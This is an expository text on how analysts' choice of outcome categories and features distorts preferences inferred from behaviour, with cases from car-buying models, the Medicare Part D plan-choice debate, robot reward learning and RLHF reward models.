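In the simulation, averaging tripled the estimated value of fuel economy, so taking a ratio of coefficients didn't protect the estimate. Averaging also made a slight dislike of manual gearboxes look like a liking for them, and using 10,000 households instead of 500 didn't remove either error. McFadden's method got the value of fuel economy nearly right only because its errors in two coefficients canceled out, and it made the same mistake about gearboxes. The method assumes features within a class are normally distributed, which is hard to satisfy when nearly half of the real classes contain three versions or fewer.

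Wong and colleagues consider the $5,449 estimate the most plausible of the three for real buyers, but it is hard to take literally. At 11,000 miles a year, saving a cent a mile comes to $110 a year, or $1,540 over the 14 years they assume a car lasts. Buyers would be paying more than three times what they could save. Buyers may overestimate the savings or like efficient cars for other reasons. The model may also understate how much they dislike high prices, because expensive cars tend to have attractive features missing from the data.

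Adding up the versions' probabilities did best in the simulation partly because Wong and colleagues generated the choices from a plain logit over versions. Their simulation included 55 versions of the Ford F-150. If those versions have equal V, plain logit gives the truck an advantage of ln 55, about 4 units of utility, over an equally good vehicle with one version. But real buyers probably see versions of the same truck as near duplicates, like a red bus and a blue bus. If so, an analyst using plain logit can match the truck's actual sales only by inferring that buyers dislike something about it.

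## Did Medicare enrollees choose badly, or did they value something the model left out?

In 2006 Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, began to cover prescription drugs. Private insurers sell this coverage, called Part D, and a typical enrollee could choose from more than 40 stand-alone drug plans. She knew each plan's premium in advance but could only estimate her share of her drug costs. Under the standard plan, she paid a $250 deductible and then a quarter of the cost of her drugs. She then entered a gap, nicknamed the donut hole, in which she paid the full cost until her drugs for the year had cost $5,100. Many insurers also sold plans with lower deductibles or some coverage in the gap.

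*Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly* (Abaluck and Gruber 2011) used pharmacy records for 477,393 enrollees to calculate what each person's 2006 prescriptions would have cost under every plan available to her. Only 12.2 percent had chosen the cheapest plan, and the average enrollee could have saved 30.9 percent of her spending on premiums and drugs. Fear of large bills explained little of this, since more than 70 percent could have chosen a cheaper plan without facing greater variation in costs.

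### Three mistakes

Abaluck and Gruber then fitted a logit model in which the utility of a plan is

u = β₀ × premium + β₁ × expected drug costs + β₂ × variance of drug costs + λ × other financial features + δ × quality + ε.

Drug costs here are only what the enrollee pays herself, and the other financial features include the deductible and any coverage in the gap. The model predicts three things about an enrollee who understands her options:

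- β₀ equals β₁, because a dollar costs her the same whether she pays it to the insurer or the pharmacist.
- λ is zero, because a deductible matters only through its effect on her costs.
- β₂ is negative, because she dislikes risk.

The condition on λ is an exclusion restriction that merges outcomes. Two plans with the same premium, quality and spread of possible drug costs count as the same outcome, even if only one has a deductible.

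The estimates violated all three conditions. In one version of the model, an extra $100 in premiums lowered a plan's utility by 0.499, while an extra $100 in drug costs lowered it by only 0.096. Charging $100 more in premiums to save the enrollee $300 in drug costs would therefore lower a plan's utility by 0.211 (0.499 − 0.288), even though the enrollee would be $200 better off. Enrollees also seemed willing to pay over $300 for full coverage in the gap, on top of whatever it saved them. They gave almost no weight to variance, but Abaluck and Gruber trusted this result least because risk is hard to measure.

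To measure the cost of these mistakes, they wrote a second utility function that enrollees ought to maximize. It gives premiums and drug costs equal weight, keeps variance and quality, and drops the other financial features and ε. By this standard, enrollees lost the equivalent of 27 percent of their total costs by not choosing the best plan.

### Adding attributes

Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2015), in *Which Models Can We Trust to Evaluate Consumer Decision Making?*, repeated the analysis with Medicare's own records, which show the plan each person chose. Abaluck and Gruber had to infer the plan from pharmacy payments, and when several plans fitted, they assigned one at random.

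The better data overturned one of the original paper's most striking results, that people with low drug bills were as likely to buy gap coverage as people with high ones. In Medicare's records, 5.7 percent of people at the tenth percentile of drug spending bought gap coverage, against 23.3 percent at the eighty-fifth. Abaluck and Gruber accepted the correction in their reply, *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly* (2016). They added that only 22 percent of the people who would have saved money with gap coverage had chosen it, and that the rest would have saved an average of $590.

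Ketcham and colleagues also replaced the logit model with a test that assumes much less about utility. A plan is dominated if another available plan is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. An enrollee who knows all the options and prefers more of each good attribute would never choose a dominated plan, however she weighs the attributes. The table shows the share of enrollees from 2006 to 2010 who chose undominated plans.

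| Attributes that may matter to the enrollee | Share choosing an undominated plan |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | 8% |
| Expected cost and variance | 27% |
| Expected cost, variance and Medicare's quality score | 41% |
| Expected cost, variance and brand | 79% |
| Same as above, with looser assumptions about expected drug use (2007–2010 only) | 86% |

Suppose an enrollee's plan costs her $1,300 a year, while another costs $1,000 and carries less risk. Her plan is dominated on cost and variance. But if her plan has a quality score of 3.6 and the other has 3.5, her plan is no longer dominated once quality is added to the list, because she might value the extra tenth of a point at more than $300. Apart from exact ties, adding an attribute can never make an undominated plan dominated, because a rival plan would still have to match it on all the old attributes.

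Brand, which replaces the quality score in the fourth row, has an especially large effect because brands have no agreed order from worst to best, so only a plan from the same insurer can dominate the enrollee's choice. This in effect splits "$1,000 a year with this much risk" into a separate outcome for each insurer. If the researchers had also split it by plan name, every choice would have passed, as with menu labels.

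The first four rows assume that each person foresaw exactly which drugs she would buy. The last row allows for enrollees who expected to need the same drugs as last year, so a rival plan must be cheaper both for the drugs a person went on to buy and for those she bought the year before.

Ketcham and colleagues had good reasons to think brands might matter. Insurers differ in their customer service, their pharmacies, and how often they require approval before paying for a drug. In a 2006 survey, 90 percent of enrollees said a company's reputation was important or very important to their choice.

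### Could a random chooser pass?

Abaluck and Gruber objected that the test loses power as the number of attributes grows, a problem that also affects GARP. If an enrollee chooses a plan that costs her thousands of dollars more than another insurer's, her choice still passes a test that allows any taste for brands. They found that more than 5 percent of enrollees in 2006 could have saved over $1,000 by switching plans.

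About 48 percent of enrollees in 2006 had chosen a brand with no dominated plan for them, so they passed automatically. Among the other 52 percent, 38 percent chose a dominated plan, compared with the 46 percent who would have if they had picked randomly among their brand's plans. Random choice within brands would therefore have produced an overall pass rate of about 76 percent, close to the 80 percent that enrollees achieved.

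The objection is weaker for later years. By 2010, 23 percent of those who could have chosen a dominated plan from their brand did so, while the figure for random choice was still 46 percent. Abaluck and Gruber thought 23 percent was very high, given that most brands offered only two or three plans. They also argued that the number of dominated choices is a poor guide to how much money people lose. In a separate study, *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance* (2016), they found that losses had grown over time, mainly because of changes in premiums and drug costs, and that enrollees had learned little. Fewer dominated choices are compatible with larger losses, since people can get better at comparing one insurer's plans while still choosing an insurer that costs them too much.

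### What would a brand have to be worth?

Ketcham and colleagues knew that their test could count a choice as rational even if only extreme tastes would explain it, so they also estimated how much enrollees would have to value their brands for their choices to be rational. They compared the cost of each person's plan with that of the most expensive plan that beat it on cost and risk and was not itself dominated on those attributes. The median difference was $47 a year, which seems a plausible amount to pay for a trusted insurer.

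Abaluck and Gruber used an example to show why $47 is too low. Suppose an enrollee chooses plan A. Plan B costs $10 less and is slightly less risky, while plan C costs $300 less and is exactly as risky as A. The first method requires her to value A's brand at only $10 more than B's. But she also turned down C, so she must value something about A at $300 or more compared with C. When they compared each choice with the cheapest plan that was no riskier, the extra value needed to explain the choice had a median of $166 and a mean of $246.

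Abaluck and Gruber are right about this. A rational choice has to be better than every other available plan, not just the one closest in price. Ketcham and colleagues' own median also rises to $138 if they assume that the value of a brand doesn't depend on a plan's cost or risk. It is harder to say whether $166 is too much to pay for a brand.

If brands are worth that much, we might expect the services they offer to explain why. Abaluck and Gruber checked three of the suggested explanations:

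- **Mail-order drugs.** When they excluded everyone who used them, their estimate of the loss hardly changed.
- **Pharmacies.** The share of pharmacies in an insurer's network had no reliable effect on choices.
- **Prior approval.** Rules requiring approval before the insurer pays for a drug did affect choices, but allowing for them left the estimated loss almost unchanged.

This is evidence against those explanations, but it can't rule out that enrollees valued something nobody measured, such as an insurer's reputation. They also argued that having the same insurer as one's spouse makes the decision easier but brings no direct benefit. That seems too strict, because a couple may well find it easier to handle paperwork from one insurer than from two.

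### Whose error is the error term?

Abaluck and Gruber left the error term, ε, out of the second utility function, which meant treating it as a mistake rather than an unseen preference. When Ketcham and colleagues repeated the calculation, they got a loss of 27.8 percent when they treated ε as a mistake and 9.2 percent when they treated it as a preference. Just over two thirds of the larger loss therefore came from this assumption.

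They also fitted a model that ruled out all three of the original mistakes. Counting ε as a mistake still produced a loss of 139.5 percent of costs, more than enrollees had spent. This is a good reason to distrust the method when a model fits poorly, because anything the model fails to explain can be counted as a loss.

Abaluck and Gruber replied that Ketcham and colleagues had changed a second assumption. The logit model estimates an average effect for each brand, which is higher for popular brands. Ketcham and colleagues counted these effects as part of what was good for enrollees, whereas the original paper had counted only the official quality score. Abaluck and Gruber then used Medicare's records to calculate the loss for 2006 under each combination of assumptions.

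| | ε is a mistake | ε is a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Brand effects don't count as preferences | 19.6% | 16.4% |
| Brand effects count as preferences | 24.3% | 9.4% |

Whether ε is treated as a mistake or a preference makes little difference in the preferred version of the model, which leaves out brand effects, but it makes a large difference if brand effects count. Counting them raises the estimated loss when ε is treated as a mistake. If half of all enrollees choose one insurer, the model assigns its brand a high value, and everyone who chose another insurer then seems to have given up that value by mistake. If ε is a preference, they may simply have had different tastes.

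When both brand effects and ε count as preferences, only the original three mistakes can cause a loss. Abaluck and Gruber then estimate the loss at $134 per person a year, and Ketcham and colleagues estimate it at $125. The two teams therefore nearly agree on the cost of those mistakes when they make the same assumption about what else enrollees may value.

### Would people pay for a letter in a code?

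Ketcham and colleagues suspected that even the three mistakes might partly reflect features missing from the model. To test this, they added attributes that nobody could have cared about. The research data identify each plan by an encrypted three-character code that enrollees never see. They counted how often each character appeared in a plan's code and added the counts to the model. According to the model, enrollees would pay $106 to replace two r's in the code with two x's, but only $15 to get rid of a $250 deductible.

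Nobody chose a plan for its x's, so the counts must have been correlated with something that did affect choices. A deductible could also be correlated with features missing from the model, and its coefficient might then make enrollees appear to have made a mistake when they hadn't.

Abaluck and Gruber replied that the codes weren't random, since popular plans, for example, might have applied to Medicare earlier and received similar codes. They also thought that replacing two characters at once, and always comparing them with x, had exaggerated the effect. In their own version, removing the deductible was worth $287, while no single character changed a plan's value by more than $71. Each x lowered a plan's value and each r raised it, the reverse of what Ketcham and colleagues had found.

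That disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the smaller coefficients. But both teams found that enrollees would pay over $300 for full gap coverage beyond its effect on their expected costs and measured risk, far more than for any of the meaningless attributes. A missing feature would have to be unusually important to explain that. As one possible explanation, Ketcham and colleagues suggest that gap coverage may help retired people on fixed monthly incomes by spreading costs more evenly over the year.

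The teams also tested which model better predicted choices in other regions. Ketcham and colleagues found that their simpler model, which excluded the three mistakes, did as well as or better than Abaluck and Gruber's on 12 of 14 measures, such as the share of people with gap coverage. Abaluck and Gruber predicted each plan's market share and found an average error of 11.99 percentage points for their model, compared with 12.86 for the simpler one.

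### What the data couldn't decide

The exchange corrected the earlier account of gap coverage and showed that a $47 preference for brands doesn't explain the typical choice. There is still good evidence that many enrollees made mistakes in the program's first year, since some chose a plan that was worse on both cost and risk than another from the same insurer. Even calling these choices mistakes assumes that the two plans didn't differ in some other way that mattered to enrollees.

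The size of the total loss still depends on whether brand effects and ε are preferences. Abaluck and Gruber defended their assumption with a survey in which 73 percent of older people, 91 percent of pharmacists and 92 percent of doctors said the drug benefit was too complicated. The survey makes it more likely that enrollees made mistakes, but it doesn't show which choices were mistakes.

They also suggested telling people which plan is cheapest and seeing whether they switch. In an earlier experiment, cost information led some people to switch, but fewer than Abaluck and Gruber's model predicted for fully informed enrollees. The people who stayed may have valued something about their plans, or may not have paid attention. Asking people who had to change plans whether they regretted it could help distinguish these explanations.

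### Plans that differ only in money

Researchers can also study menus of plans with the same insurer, doctors and services. Brand preference then can't explain why someone chose the more expensive plan. Suppose two otherwise identical plans have deductibles of $1,000 and $500, and the one with the lower deductible costs $600 more in premiums. The lower deductible can save an employee at most $500, so she loses at least $100 by choosing it, however ill she becomes.

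Such menus are common in American workplaces. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, looked at firms that offered both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. At roughly half of them, the high-deductible plan was financially better across a wide range of health needs, and it typically saved over $500 a year.

*Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) studied 23,894 employees at a US firm whose health plans differed only in premiums and in how they shared costs. Most employees chose dominated plans, and the extra spending came to about 24 percent of their premiums. These choices are much stronger evidence of mistakes than the Medicare data, because neither brand preferences nor beliefs about future illness can explain them.

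A modeler could still count "$600 paid in premiums" and "$600 paid in medical bills" as different outcomes, and infer that employees hate unexpected bills enough to pay extra to avoid them. Bhargava and colleagues tested this with hypothetical choices and concluded that people chose dominated plans mainly because they didn't understand insurance, rather than because they knew the cost and still preferred a low deductible.

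## How do features and option lists change the reward a machine infers?

The employees choosing health plans had a short menu that their employer had drawn up, but a person guiding a robot arm across a table has no such menu. To infer that person's reward function, an engineer has to list the paths the person could have taken and the things they might care about. Both lists create outcome categories, and a mistake in either can change the inferred reward.

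### What can the reward depend on?

Most systems describe each situation by a few numbers called features, such as the cup's height above the table or its distance from a laptop. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of these features and learn by estimating the weights. Situations with the same feature values must therefore get the same reward, even if they differ in other ways. If the only features are height and distance from the laptop, carrying an open cup of coffee 10 centimeters from the laptop counts as the same outcome as carrying a sealed one at the same height and distance. A person who keeps open cups well away from the laptop but carries sealed ones close to it will seem to care moderately about the laptop and to behave somewhat erratically.

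The engineer also decides what the reward is assigned to. The earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning assigned it to states, and some later work to state-action pairs. Skalse and Abate let it depend on the next state as well, so each transition can have its own reward. When reward is assigned to states, eating at a particular shop has the same value however the customer got there. Shah's construction applies when reward is assigned to whole histories, and any possible behavior can then be made to earn the maximum.

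A reward that distinguishes more outcomes can fit more policies. On a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves from each, a policy has 300 independent probabilities, because the fourth probability on each square follows from the other three. A reward for every combination of square and move has 400 numbers, and under the logit rule it can fit any policy that gives every move some chance. A reward that depends only on the square has 100 numbers, so it cannot fit most policies, and a poor fit can reveal that something is wrong.

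Attaching reward to transitions adds distinctions that behavior can't reveal. Suppose a vending machine gives coffee or tea with equal probability. A drinker who values the coffee at 2 and the tea at 0 will press the button as often as one who values both at 1, since a press is worth 1 on average to each. If a mechanic adjusts the machine to give coffee 90 percent of the time, a press becomes worth 1.8 to the first drinker but stays at 1 for the second. Watching them choose between coffee and tea at home wouldn't tell them apart, because this model treats coffee from the machine as a separate outcome.

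A list can also contain the wrong level of outcome. De Font-Reaulx points out that a learner that sees Miriam get a flu shot may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 to her and the shot cuts her risk from 10 to 4 percent, so the shot is worth 6. In a year when the vaccine doesn't work, the shot is worth nothing to her, but a learner whose list includes "vaccinated" but not "has flu" will still recommend it.

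### The walker and the donut shop

Alice, the simulated walker from the first section, sets off for a vegetarian café but ends up at the farther of two donut shops. Evans and colleagues explain this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.

In a simplified version, k is 1, the café meal is worth 10 and a donut is worth 5.5. The nearer donut shop is 5 steps from the start. The café is 8 steps from the start, and after the first 5 steps toward it Alice reaches a corner one step from the other donut shop.

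| Where Alice is | Value of the café | Value of the nearest donut |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/9 = 1.11 | 5.5/6 = 0.92 |
| At the corner | 10/4 = 2.50 | 5.5/2 = 2.75 |

She therefore heads for the café and gives in at the corner. Evans and colleagues call her a naive planner because she doesn't foresee the change. A sophisticated planner with the same tastes would expect to give in, and would take a 9-step route that avoids the corner, since 10/10 = 1 is still better than 0.92.

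The reward a learner infers from Alice's walk depends on its assumptions. If it assumes that she chooses nearly optimally and treats all donuts as one outcome, it infers that she probably prefers donuts and counts her walk past the nearer shop as noise. If it allows for naive discounting, it can infer that she prefers the café. A learner that splits "donut" by route can give the highest reward to a donut reached by the café road, which explains the walk without noise or bias.

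The models have different implications for someone bringing Alice lunch. The near-optimal model implies that they should bring a donut, and the discounting model implies that they should bring the café meal. The route-splitting model gives no answer, because a delivered donut involves no route and is therefore a new outcome.

More observations could distinguish between the explanations. If the second donut shop moved to 4 steps from the corner, a donut would be worth only 5.5/5 = 1.1 to Alice when she reached the corner, and the discounting model predicts that she would walk on to the café. A learner that had inferred a large enough reward for donuts by the café road would predict that she would still turn off.

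In the experiment where the two shops could differ in value, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain a walk in their own words, without telling them about the walker's past choices or what she knew. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk, and 40 explained a sophisticated planner's. False beliefs, such as not knowing that the nearer shop was open, and preferences, such as liking the farther shop better, ranked above temptation in both the people's answers and the model's. This may be because temptation explains Alice's walk only within a narrow range of values. In the example above, with the café worth 10, the donut must be worth between 5 and about 6.7, whereas a preference for the farther shop works with a much wider range.

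The people in the first section who blamed temptation had already seen the walker go to the café twice. A second group who saw the same evidence rated avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the longer route. So people seem more willing to infer a bias when they have independent evidence of what the walker likes.

When 50 people judged the walker who ate donuts twice and went to the café once, 54 percent agreed with the model that she preferred the café. The margin of error is 7 points, so opinion could easily be evenly split. Agreement with onlookers is also weak evidence that the model is right, since nobody has checked whether onlookers judge such cases correctly, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

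### Nine ways to go right

Even with the right features, the list of options can distort the inferred reward. Suppose a person walks around an obstacle, going left half the time and right half the time, and doesn't care which. The engineer's list contains one path to the left and nine nearly identical paths to the right. If every path on the right has the same reward, the logit rule requires

exp(left) = 9 exp(right),

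so the learner infers that going left is better by ln 9, or about 2.2. With 99 paths on the right, the gap would be 4.6.

This is the red bus and blue bus problem again, but a bus company runs a definite number of buses. Paths vary continuously, so their number depends on how the engineer's software samples them. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed dividing each path's weight by the number of similar paths on the list:

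P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / Σ similarity to each path on the list.

The sum includes the path itself, with a similarity of 1. If the nine paths on the right are perfect duplicates and have nothing in common with the left one, each gets a ninth of its usual weight, and the inferred gap falls to zero. If each pair on the right instead has a similarity of 0.5, each path's sum is 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5. The nine paths together count as 9/5 = 1.8 paths, and the inferred gap is ln 1.8, or about 0.6.

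They tested the rule by asking people online to choose a path across a small grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 percent of 40 people went left. When the grid had two more good paths on the right, 41 percent of another 37 people went left. For this second grid, the logit rule predicts 23 percent and the similarity rule 47.5 percent. A learner using the logit rule would have concluded from the second grid that left was better by about 0.7, although choices on the first had shown a slight preference for right. The sample is small and the task simple, but the result is clearly closer to the similarity rule's prediction.

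The results with a real robot arm were mixed. Twelve people demonstrated how to carry a mug, and Bobu and colleagues repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative paths. With a single demonstration of avoiding a laptop, the similarity rule gave more consistent answers than the logit rule when the samples had 100 paths or fewer, and made no clear difference with 300 or more. With all twelve demonstrations together, the logit rule was more consistent. Greater consistency doesn't imply greater accuracy, which couldn't be measured because the people's true rewards were unknown.

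The similarity rule also needs the right features, because it measures how far apart two paths are in feature space. If one path on the right passes a friend's house and the features don't include the friend, the rule will treat that path as a duplicate of the others on the right, even though the walker doesn't. The rule's bandwidth sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A very small bandwidth makes every path its own category, and a very large one makes them all duplicates. Bobu and colleagues set the bandwidth automatically from the spread of the sampled paths, but that spread may not match the differences people notice.

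### Options the person never considered

The list can also contain options that the person overlooked. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye and she never noticed a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

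They simulated this problem on grids where the person wanted to reach a goal quickly and avoid lava. In each run they gave the person one list of paths and the learner another. They then measured how much true reward the learner lost by using the wrong list, compared with a learner that knew the person's list. Each row of the table averages 24 runs, and a negative loss means that the wrong list happened to help.

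| Who has the best path on their list? | Learner's list compared with the person's | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Leaves out some of her paths | 0.04 |
| Both | Has all of her paths and more | −0.04 |
| Both | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 |
| Only the learner | Has all of her paths and more | 0.23 |
| Only the learner | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row. The last average is high because of a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. To see how these arise, suppose the person notices only two paths, which cross 8 and 9 squares of lava, and takes the one with 8. If the learner's list contains her path and others that cross 0, 2 and 4 squares, she seems to have picked the path with the most lava. The learner then infers that she likes lava, when in fact she dislikes it. Adding the path with 9 squares to the list would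 give the learner at least one comparison in which she chose less lava.

The errors in the first two rows cancel out because the simulated person picks the best path from either list when both contain it. Swapping the lists therefore turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one, so the average over random pairs is zero. Real oversights aren't random in this way. In a separate test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they took "goal" to mean "end". She had to cross lava that she could have avoided by never finishing, and the learner's mistake about her list caused a loss of 0.67.

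Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a long list of options, since the worst errors happened when its list left out paths that the person had considered. This is sensible, but a longer list is also likely to contain more near duplicates, which distort the inference when the learner uses the logit rule. An engineer who follows the advice should probably also correct for similarity between options.

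### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how far a person's behavior can differ from a learner's model of it before the inferred reward is wrong. They assume unlimited data, so any errors come from the model.

If the learner only needs to find out which behavior is best, the logit rule works as long as the action the person takes most often in each state is the best one, whatever the exact probabilities. Occasional slips are therefore harmless, but the rule can fail if a bias is strong enough to make a worse action the usual one. For example, if Alice values the café more, her best action at the corner is to keep walking, but she turns off.

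The learner may also need to rank all the ways a person could behave, for example because the best one is unavailable. Under the logit rule, the only mistake it can then tolerate is about the overall level of noise. Someone who is careful near the laptop and careless elsewhere violates this condition, since one noise level can't describe both. A learner that assumes people choose perfectly can't tolerate any error under either standard.

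These theorems change little if the engineer restricts the reward to certain features, or to states and actions, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction. They don't cover the case of a missing feature, because the true reward is then outside the set the learner considers.

Mistakes about the environment can be worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate, or in the probabilities of moving between states, can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose the vending machine gives coffee 51 percent of the time, the learner assumes 50 percent, and the drinker doesn't care about either drink. Under the learner's assumption, her indifference to the button fits a reward of 0 for both drinks, but it also fits 5,000 for coffee and −5,000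 for tea. At the real odds, the second reward gives each press an expected reward of 100, so a robot that acted on it would keep pressing the button.

This is a worst case, and a learner with a mild preference for small numbers would avoid it. Splitting the reward by transition makes such rewards possible, so coarser categories can help. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of rewards may remove the problem, but the restricted set still has to contain the true reward. In experiments that Skalse and Abate summarize, Chan and colleagues (2021) confirmed that wrong models of behavior can cause large errors, but found that the errors shrink as the models improve.

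### How a missing feature shows up

When the feature a person cares about isn't on the machine's list, her behavior looks random. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) used this apparent randomness as a warning that a feature may be missing. Their robot estimates the feature weights together with β, which is 1/σ in the logit rule and is high when the person seems to choose precisely.

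In one of their examples, the robot has features for efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. A flawless simulated demonstration of keeping a cup near the table gives a high β and the right weights. A real person's shakier demonstration gives the right weights with a lower β. But a flawless demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body gives the lowest values of β and leaves the weights unclear, because distance from the body isn't one of the robot's features. The robot can then stop and ask for help.

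For physical corrections, the robot compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. Its estimate of β is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two forces. Suppose the only feature is height above the table, and pushing straight down with a force of 3 would have lowered the arm as far as the person did. If she pushed with a force of 3.2, the difference is 1.24. If she pushed with a force of 5, mostly sideways to straighten the cup, the difference is 16, and the estimate of β is about 13 times lower. A robot with a fixed β would conclude from the second push that she wanted the cup lower, but a robot that estimates β this way mostly ignores it.

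Ignoring the push avoids a wrong inference but doesn't teach the robot to keep the cup upright. The method can also fail to detect a missing feature when a listed feature happens to vary with it. If the person always sits behind the laptop, the robot can explain her demonstrations fairly well as avoiding the laptop, and β may stay high. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as feature lists grow, because a richer list can explain more behavior by accident. They think only more varied demonstrations can solve this problem.

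### Asking people what matters

Work from 2026 tries to get the missing information from people directly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study features that are on the list but that the person's demonstrations don't settle. They give each feature its own β, so that the probability of a path depends on

Σ β_i × weight_i × feature_i.

Only the product of β and the weight affects behavior, just as only the product of probability and utility affects how someone bets. If the cup's distance from the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, tells her which one it is uncertain about, and asks for new demonstrations.

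In simulations, this method recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm, and naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and first showing people the robot's current behavior made it worse by 0.016. The differences are statistically reliable but small. The experimenters told everyone to care about all four features and always named the right one, so the study didn't test whether the method can recognize real indifference. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to decide which pairs of behaviors a person should compare.

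Merker and colleagues assume that the engineer already has a list of candidate features. In one simulation, they had a language model remove features, such as distance from an apple, that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. This saves people from pointless questions, but it builds in a judgment about what people may reasonably care about, so a user with an unusual concern would never be asked about it.

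Other methods learn features that aren't on the list. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, build on a 2021 method in which a person teaches a new feature by moving the robot from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. If a cup stands beside a laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. From these movements, none of the models they tested could learn that only the laptop mattered. When they kept the robot's path fixed and moved the laptop instead, one of their models learned roughly the right feature.

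Ngui and colleagues also tried to teach a robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The older method had no information about the cup, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. The new models had that information and learned from demonstrations with an open cup to avoid the laptop. For closed cups, the researchers added "no preference" demonstrations, which trained the models to give every position along a path the same value, in effect merging those outcomes. Two of the three new models then had almost no error for closed cups.

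The researchers produced all of these demonstrations themselves and plan to study how other people would use the system. They also wrote the list of attributes an object can have, such as open, fragile or hot. If a user cared only about laptops that belonged to someone else, the models would have no attribute to distinguish those laptops from others.

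## What is lost when judgments made in different contexts are pooled?

The robots in the previous section learned from one person's demonstrations. Companies that train chatbots usually learn a single reward from the pooled judgments of many people, who may disagree about what makes an answer good. Pooling can merge outcomes that people value differently. A similar problem arises when researchers pool a language model's own choices to work out what it values.

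### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer fits a reward model, usually a neural network, which gives each answer a numerical reward r. The model predicts the picks with the logit rule, so the predicted probability that answer a beats answer b depends only on the difference between r(a) and r(b). Fitting adjusts the rewards to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards.

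When judgments are pooled, each answer is one outcome category with one reward, regardless of who judged it or why. If *a* beats *b* in 80 percent of comparisons, the inferred reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap is the same whether every rater picks *a* four times out of five or four fifths of raters always pick *a* and the rest always pick *b*, so the model treats firm disagreement between raters as if each rater were unsure.

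*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common refinement that gives each rater a separate β, the measure of precision from the previous section. This helps if some raters are careless. But if the model still assumes that all raters share one reward, a rater who consistently disagrees with the majority will look careless too, and her choices will count for less.

### Popular answers and valuable answers

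*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the judgments but isn't an input to the reward model. One of its examples is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. The table adds made-up utilities for three possible answers.

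| Answer | Utility to richer students (80%) | Utility to poorer students (20%) | Average utility | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 2 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The Pell Grant answer has the highest average utility, but the reward model ranks it last. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, a voting rule called the Borda count. They assume that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give any answer any reward.

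The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in r(a) can't improve the predictions, which requires

Σ P(a beats b) = Σ (share of raters who prefer a to b),

where the sums run over every answer b, and a's comparison with itself counts as half a win. The left side rises with r(a), so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward. Developers often add a small penalty on large rewards to keep the estimates finite, and this doesn't change the ranking.

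*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favoring answers that many people find acceptable over answers with deep support, but the comparisons don't record how deep the support is. If the Pell Grant answer were worth only 3 to poorer students, its average utility would be 0.6, the lowest of the three, but every rater would still make the same picks. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from pooled comparisons. The Borda and average-utility rankings agree when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but they can differ when it affects some answers much more than others, as income does here.

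Average utility isn't obviously the right goal either, because it can give great influence to a few people with extreme preferences. If the developer knows each student's income, splitting the answers by income avoids much of this problem. The chatbot can then tell poorer students about the grant and give everyone else essay tips.

### Detecting a missing context

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context, which they call distributional preference learning. Instead of one reward, each answer gets a range of possible rewards. In one version, the model estimates a mean and a variance for each answer, and the researchers then calculate

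r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers).

If the means have a variance of 3 and the average variance within answers is 1, r² is 0.75, and the model attributes the remaining quarter of the variation to hidden context.

They tested this on a data set from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The estimated r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, but only 0.53 for the two together. The method therefore detected the mixture of aims without information about which aim each comparison served.

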